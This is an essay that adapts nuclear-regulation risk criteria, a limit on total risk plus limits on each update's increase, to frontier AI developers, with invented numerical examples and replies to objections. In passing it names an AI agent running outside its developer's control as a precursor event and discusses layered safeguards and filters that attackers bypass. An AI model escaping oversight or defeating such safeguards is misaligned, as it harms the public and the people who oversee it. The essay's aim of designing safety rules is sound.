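A two-part criterion for AI would limit both the total risk from a developer's systems and the increase in risk from any one update. Published work supports a limit on total risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers set a level of risk and commit to staying below it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, gave one policy 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance because words like "acceptable" left the decision to the developer. The idea of linking a total limit to limits on changes comes from Regulatory Guide 1.174, and applying it to AI is an inference from the guide's record. Most drafting advice is also inference, because writers on AI risk models have focused on estimating risk and said less about when to refuse an increase.

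### The harm and its unit

The NRC set its limits on core damage and large early releases, which are easier to estimate than deaths. An AI rule needs an event that two assessors would recognize in the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, cites an example from California's law on frontier AI, an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

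AI has no obvious equivalent of core damage. Most developers use a capability threshold as a stand-in for risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that a capability mainly shows that harm is possible and often doesn't reflect outside factors, such as who is likely to attack. A better candidate might be a serious event one step before public harm, such as the theft of a dangerous model or an AI agent running outside its developer's control. These events should be more common than disasters, so evidence about them would arrive sooner. A rule could limit the frequency of both these events and disasters, as the NRC limits both CDF and LERF.

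The NRC counts accidents per reactor-year. Counting per model-year would let an AI developer spread its risk over ten models and have each one pass. Counting per use would let the total permitted risk grow with use. US aviation rules, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, allow failures that prevent safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours, so ten times the flying permits ten times the accidents. AI use can grow tenfold much faster than flying can. The safest measure is the chance of at least one defined event in a calendar year from everything the developer runs or has released. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also calculate the yearly probability of at least one successful incident in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

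### Whose total counts

The guide sets a limit for each reactor but none for the whole fleet. This is tolerable because most accidents at different plants are independent and the number of plants changes slowly, but neither condition holds for AI models.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. The public cares about this total, but it cannot be used to judge a single developer's update until someone divides it among developers. If society accepted a risk of 10^-2 a year and there were ten developers, equal shares would give each 10^-3. If an eleventh developer then joined, the others would have to accept smaller shares or the total would exceed the limit.

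*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a score that could be used to weight the shares. A coordinator would multiply a model's effective training compute by ratings for its autonomy and its reach, much as bank regulators weight assets by risk. Both ratings are relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the sector, so an unchanged model's score falls whenever those leading models become more autonomous or more widely deployed. The score could help divide a total at one moment, but it is a poor way to limit the total over time.

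A binding limit is best applied to the developer, because the developer decides on updates and cannot escape the limit by renaming a model. The limit should cover old models still in use and models used only internally.

### The starting point for an increase

Ziosi and colleagues write that AI developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving.

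Murray and colleagues start from a world without AI, which would be a fixed baseline but is becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect attackers to use AI in ways that are hard to see, so only experiments with recruited participants may show how much AI adds.

The NRC's before-and-after comparison works well for AI too. Comparing the developer's own systems just before and after an update isolates what the update changes. A second comparison with a fixed date, like the one at Brunswick, keeps small increases in risk from going uncounted as the baseline moves. A comparison with rivals is useful context, but it should not increase the amount of risk the developer is allowed to add.

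The rule also has to define what counts as an update. A reactor has a licensing basis that lets an inspector tell when the plant has departed from it. An AI developer would need a similar description of each system as deployed, covering the model, its tools, its safeguards and who has access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends re-testing the affected parts after any material change in training data, later training methods, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or the way the developer releases the model. Weakening a safeguard should also count as an update.

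A developer who discovers a danger in an unchanged system should count it toward the total risk at once, rather than treat it as an update. This would avoid the confusion over base risk that arose at Davis-Besse.

### Setting the total limit and the change limits

The NRC could connect its total limits, at least loosely, to the risks of death that people already face. AI has no comparable calculation, and published figures from different fields differ widely. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 10^-4 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10^-6 as broadly acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives an example limit of a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The harms differ, but the thousandfold gap between 10^-4 and 10 percent suggests that the number is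 mainly a political choice. The framework accordingly recommends that developers consult the public and seek guidance from regulators.

A criterion for AI could follow the British approach, which sets two risk levels and requires an operator between them to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer just under the upper level would still have to look for improvements, whereas the NRC's single total limit puts little pressure on a plant below it.

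The three-region pattern for the change limits is worth copying, but the percentages have much weaker support. A change limit is also of little use if assessors can't detect a difference that small. For AI, the smallest difference they can detect may be far more than 1 percent of the total risk.

A reactor keeps the same design for decades, but an AI developer may replace its main model within a year. A rule that refused every large increase in risk could block most new generations of models, and developers would press for exceptions until the rule had little effect. The NRC licenses a new reactor separately, not as a change to an old one. An AI rule could similarly require a full assessment of each new generation against the limit on total risk, then apply the limits on changes to later updates. To stop developers from calling every large update a new generation, the full assessment would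 have to be slower and more independent than the review of updates.

### An invented example with three updates

Suppose a rule sets a total limit of 10^-3 a year for a defined severe event, with change limits of 10^-5 and 10^-4 a year (1 and 10 percent of the total limit). A developer whose systems have an estimated total of 6 × 10^-4 a year proposes three updates, one after another. The figures are invented, and nobody has proposed these limits for AI.

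| Update | Increase per year | Total before | Total after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better search tool | 8 × 10^-6 | 6.00 × 10^-4 | 6.08 × 10^-4 | Very small: eligible at any total |
| Longer unsupervised tasks | 5 × 10^-5 | 6.08 × 10^-4 | 6.58 × 10^-4 | Small: eligible because the total is below 10^-3 |
| Direct control of industrial equipment | 2 × 10^-4 | 6.58 × 10^-4 | 8.58 × 10^-4 | Too large: refused |

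The reviewer refuses the third update because it exceeds the change limit, although the total would stay below 10^-3, the limit on the risk the public must bear. The developer could reasonably object to this. But the change limit keeps a single mistaken estimate from using up the margin, and this update would use 58 percent of what remains. If the true increase were twice the estimate, the total would be 1.06 × 10^-3, over the limit on total risk. The same error in the second update would have brought the total to only 7.08 × 10^-4.

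The developer could still add a safeguard that removes 1.2 × 10^-4 of risk, bringing the net increase down to 8 × 10^-5. The reviewer should then check that the safeguard's benefit is as well supported as the increase it offsets.

### What a tenfold uncertainty does to the example

Now suppose that each estimate could be ten times too high or ten times too low.

| Figure | Best estimate | Possible range | Possible classes |
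|---|---|---|---|
| Total at the start | 6 × 10^-4 | 6 × 10^-5 to 6 × 10^-3 | Below or above the limit |
| First update | 8 × 10^-6 | 8 × 10^-7 to 8 × 10^-5 | Very small or small |
| Second update | 5 × 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-6 to 5 × 10^-4 | Very small, small or too large |
| Third update | 2 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-5 to 2 × 10^-3 | Small or too large |

None of the three can be classified with confidence. Even the first update might deserve refusal, because an increase of 8 × 10^-5 would be unacceptable if the developer was already over the total limit. With only twofold uncertainty, the ranges for the first update and the total would also each cross a threshold.

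The drafter has to say which statistic the assessor should compare with the limit. The NRC uses the mean, and with uncertainty this wide the choice can determine whether the developer meets the limit. Suppose 6 × 10^-4 is the median of a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times higher. The mean is then about 1.6 × 10^-3, so the developer's median is below the limit but its mean is above it.

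A stricter rule would require the top of the range to stay below the limit. In the example, the best estimate of the total would have to be below 10^-4, and the developer's estimate is six times too high. The rule would give developers a strong reason to improve their estimates, but at present it might block nearly every update.

Jackson and colleagues give a reason to lean toward the strict version anyway. Assessors can model only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so many current estimates may be lower bounds, while checking risk against a limit may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds. Omitting a danger lowers an AI risk estimate just as omitting fires lowers a reactor's, but AI assessors start with a much less complete list of dangers.

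Some conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. If every estimate is off by the same factor, for instance because there are ten times as many attackers as the assessors assumed, the third update still raises the total by about 30 percent and the first by about 1 percent. A reviewer can then be fairly sure that the third update adds more risk than the first, without knowing whether either is acceptable.

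### Tests that do not depend on the estimate

The NRC requires defense in depth, safety margins and monitoring however low the calculated risk is. There is more reason to adopt this rule for AI, because estimates of AI risk are less reliable than those for nuclear plants.

A developer might guard a dangerous capability with training that makes the model refuse, a separate filter on its answers, identity checks on users and a team that investigates abuse. An update should not seriously weaken any of these layers, even if the estimated increase in risk is tiny. The reviewer should also ask whether one trick could defeat several layers. A filter built from the same model as the system it checks may fail on the same inputs. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI safeguards are recent and some have no record in real use, so a reviewer cannot assume that each of the four layers adds as much protection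 as intended.

When deciding which equipment needs the strictest requirements, the NRC also generally treats a component as important unless there is compelling evidence that it is not. An AI rule could likewise treat a capability as dangerous when it is unclear whether it is.

The NRC wants monitoring measures that reflect the possible increase in risk and reveal deterioration long before it threatens the public. An AI developer could release an update to a few users, watch for attempted misuse and expand access in stages. This works only while the developer can withdraw the update. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so an open release needs its full review beforehand.

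### The record of past changes

The NRC's guide does not limit the sum of past increases, but an AI rule should do so from the start. In the example, the developer could split the third update into three releases of about 6.7 × 10^-5 each, and each would count as small. A limit of 10^-4 on the sum of all increases since a fixed date would prevent this. The first two updates add up to 5.8 × 10^-5, so even the first of the three releases would exceed the limit.

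AI developers change their systems so often that they would quickly use up a permanent allowance for added risk. A new full assessment could reset the allowance, provided that the reviewer decides when the reset happens.

The record should also include the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and the assessors' confidence, as Jackson and colleagues recommend. For example, suppose a filter's estimated success rate assumes that attackers do not know how it works. If a description of the filter leaked, assessors could use the record to see at once which figures were out of date.

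### Who decides

The NRC staff judge an ordinary application independently, whereas AI developers mostly apply their own frameworks to their own releases. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants thought that an organization that helps build a risk model should not later audit it. Some wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators to challenge those models with independent information.

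The nuclear rules offer a model for dividing the decisions. A developer could approve very small risk increases itself, an outside reviewer could examine small ones, and a public authority could decide on larger ones and any case where the total risk is in doubt. The thresholds should be firm wherever the developer decides alone, as they are for reactor operators. If the estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, the developer in the example should approve only increases estimated below 10^-6, so it would have to send even its first update to a reviewer.

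Outside reviewers need details that could help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues report support for tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the scenarios and parameters.

### The objection that AI has no accepted PRA

A reactor PRA combines known failure rates for pumps and valves. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a neural network is hard to break into such parts. They compare modeling an AI system to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as the state of the art. They also note that assessors cannot check the risk models against the disasters they describe, because those disasters have not happened.

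The most developed alternative is the six-step method of Murray and colleagues. Assessors choose representative scenarios, break each into measurable parts, and estimate the risk with little or no use of AI. They then pick indicators such as benchmark tests and ask experts how a model that passes a given test would change each part. For example, they might ask how likely a criminal group with a model that can solve a particular coding task would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Finally, they combine the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks.

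The method is slow. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work, and few people have the necessary expertise in both AI and the danger in question. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried simulating experts with a language model. Its estimates of how much AI helps attackers changed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the researchers swapped one benchmark for another that tested similar skills. This shows consistency, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also warn that using AI to estimate the risks of AI could be circular.

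More detailed models may not solve the problem. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, but most current models treat the parameters as independent. An AI system that helps attackers write malicious software probably also helps them avoid detection, so this assumption can be badly wrong, as it was for the two pumps with shared failure data. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which represent such dependencies explicitly, but expects early ones to cover only a few critical thresholds.

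The objection is a sound argument against enforcing a line at 10^-5 today, but it is weaker against the two-part design, because a reviewer can use that design with cruder information.

One option is to rank risks without measuring them. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can give different estimates of expected damage and still identify the same measures as reducing it most. A reviewer could compare each update with earlier ones that outsiders had examined closely, then place it in a broad band like those of Wisakanto and colleagues. But ranks cannot be added, so nobody can say whether ten "low" increases equal one "high" increase. The rule would therefore need a substitute for the cumulative limit, such as a full reassessment after every third "moderate" update.

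Another option is a pessimistic bounding estimate, which the NRC accepts for results far below its limits. Suppose a developer gives a new tool only to 50 vetted companies. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing it, and each misuse had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the severe event, the increase would be 5 × 10^-6 per year. That is very small under the invented rule, provided the assumptions are pessimistic.

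Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their frequency, but this limit is loose. Thirty years without an event shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly frequency was below about 0.1. Showing that it was below 10^-3 would take about 3,000 years without an event. The historical record is also little guide to what future models will make possible.

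A drafter can also keep the structure and drop the numbers. The table illustrates in words how the two tests could work together.

| Assessed increase | Good evidence that total risk is acceptable | Total risk in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Clear decrease | Developer may proceed | Developer may proceed |
| Very small | Developer may proceed and must record it | Outside review, and the developer explains why it cannot reduce risk instead |
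| Moderate | Outside review | Refuse |
| Large | Refuse, or assess as a new generation | Refuse |

This version gives reviewers more discretion and developers less certainty. It still rules out the argument that another moderate increase is harmless because the total is already high.

### The objection from deliberate misuse

Attackers look for weaknesses in an AI system's defenses and can share what works. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests today may stop very few after someone publishes a way around it, so its failure rate is not stable like a valve's. Reactor PRAs generally exclude sabotage, so nuclear experience is of little direct help here.

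Murray and colleagues show that assessors can still structure the problem by estimating the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a success. Assessors can then find increases in risk that a capability test could miss. If an update raises the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the overall chance of success by 30 percent each, the expected number of successful attacks more than doubles.

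The estimates apply only to the time they were made, and Jackson and colleagues warn that defenders and attackers both adapt, sometimes within a single attack. The best approach is to assume an attacker who already knows how the safeguards work, and to recalculate the total whenever a new bypass appears. That assumption will sometimes overstate the risk, but it is safer than relying on a success rate that the next published technique could make obsolete.

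### The objection from rapid change after release

An operator can assume that a plant will stay much the same until someone changes it, but an AI system's risk can rise even if its developer changes nothing, because users connect it to new tools or find better ways to use it. In the example, the total after two updates is 6.58 × 10^-4. If use then doubled and the risk rose in proportion, the total would reach about 1.3 × 10^-3, and a reviewer would have no new update to refuse.

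Change limits cannot catch this, so the total limit has to apply continuously. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends re-scoring a deployment whenever its reach changes. It would also give every highly capable model a minimum score for reach, because even an isolated model can spread quickly once developers connect it to other systems. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that assessors should update risk models after events such as a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a core assumption, rather than only on a fixed schedule.

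The rule must also say what happens when total risk rises above the limit. The developer could, for example, have to restrict access or strengthen its safeguards by a set date, and release nothing that adds further risk until it has done so. Without such a clause, a regulator would face the same difficulty as the NRC at Davis-Besse, where the staff doubted the plant's safety but had no clear rule for shutting it down.

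Restricting an open-weight model after its release would come too late. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that comparing a model with existing tools at release does not show how much harm it could cause downstream. An assessor would have to estimate in advance what people could do with the model after modifying it, and include that risk in the total from the start.

### The objection from risks shared among developers

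If ten developers each stayed at the invented limit of 10^-3 a year and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one severe event would be about 1 percent a year and nearly 10 percent over a decade, even though every developer complied with the rule. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open problem how to compare risks while keeping track of such a build-up.

Misuse makes it harder, because attackers can switch between models, so every developer's marginal risk can be tiny while the total keeps rising.

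The best reply is to assign each attack to the system the attacker uses. If an attack would use developer A's model, it counts toward A's total, even if the attacker could have used B's. Except for attacks that use several systems, these totals add up to the risk for the whole field, whereas marginal risks do not. A public body could then publish the sum and lower each developer's limit if the sum grew too high.

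This solves the accounting problem, but a refusal would still do little good if rivals outside the rule offered the same capability. A two-part criterion for misuse therefore depends on most of the leading developers being subject to the same rule. Shared coverage matters less for harm that a developer's own systems cause by themselves, so it would be better to try the criterion on those risks first.
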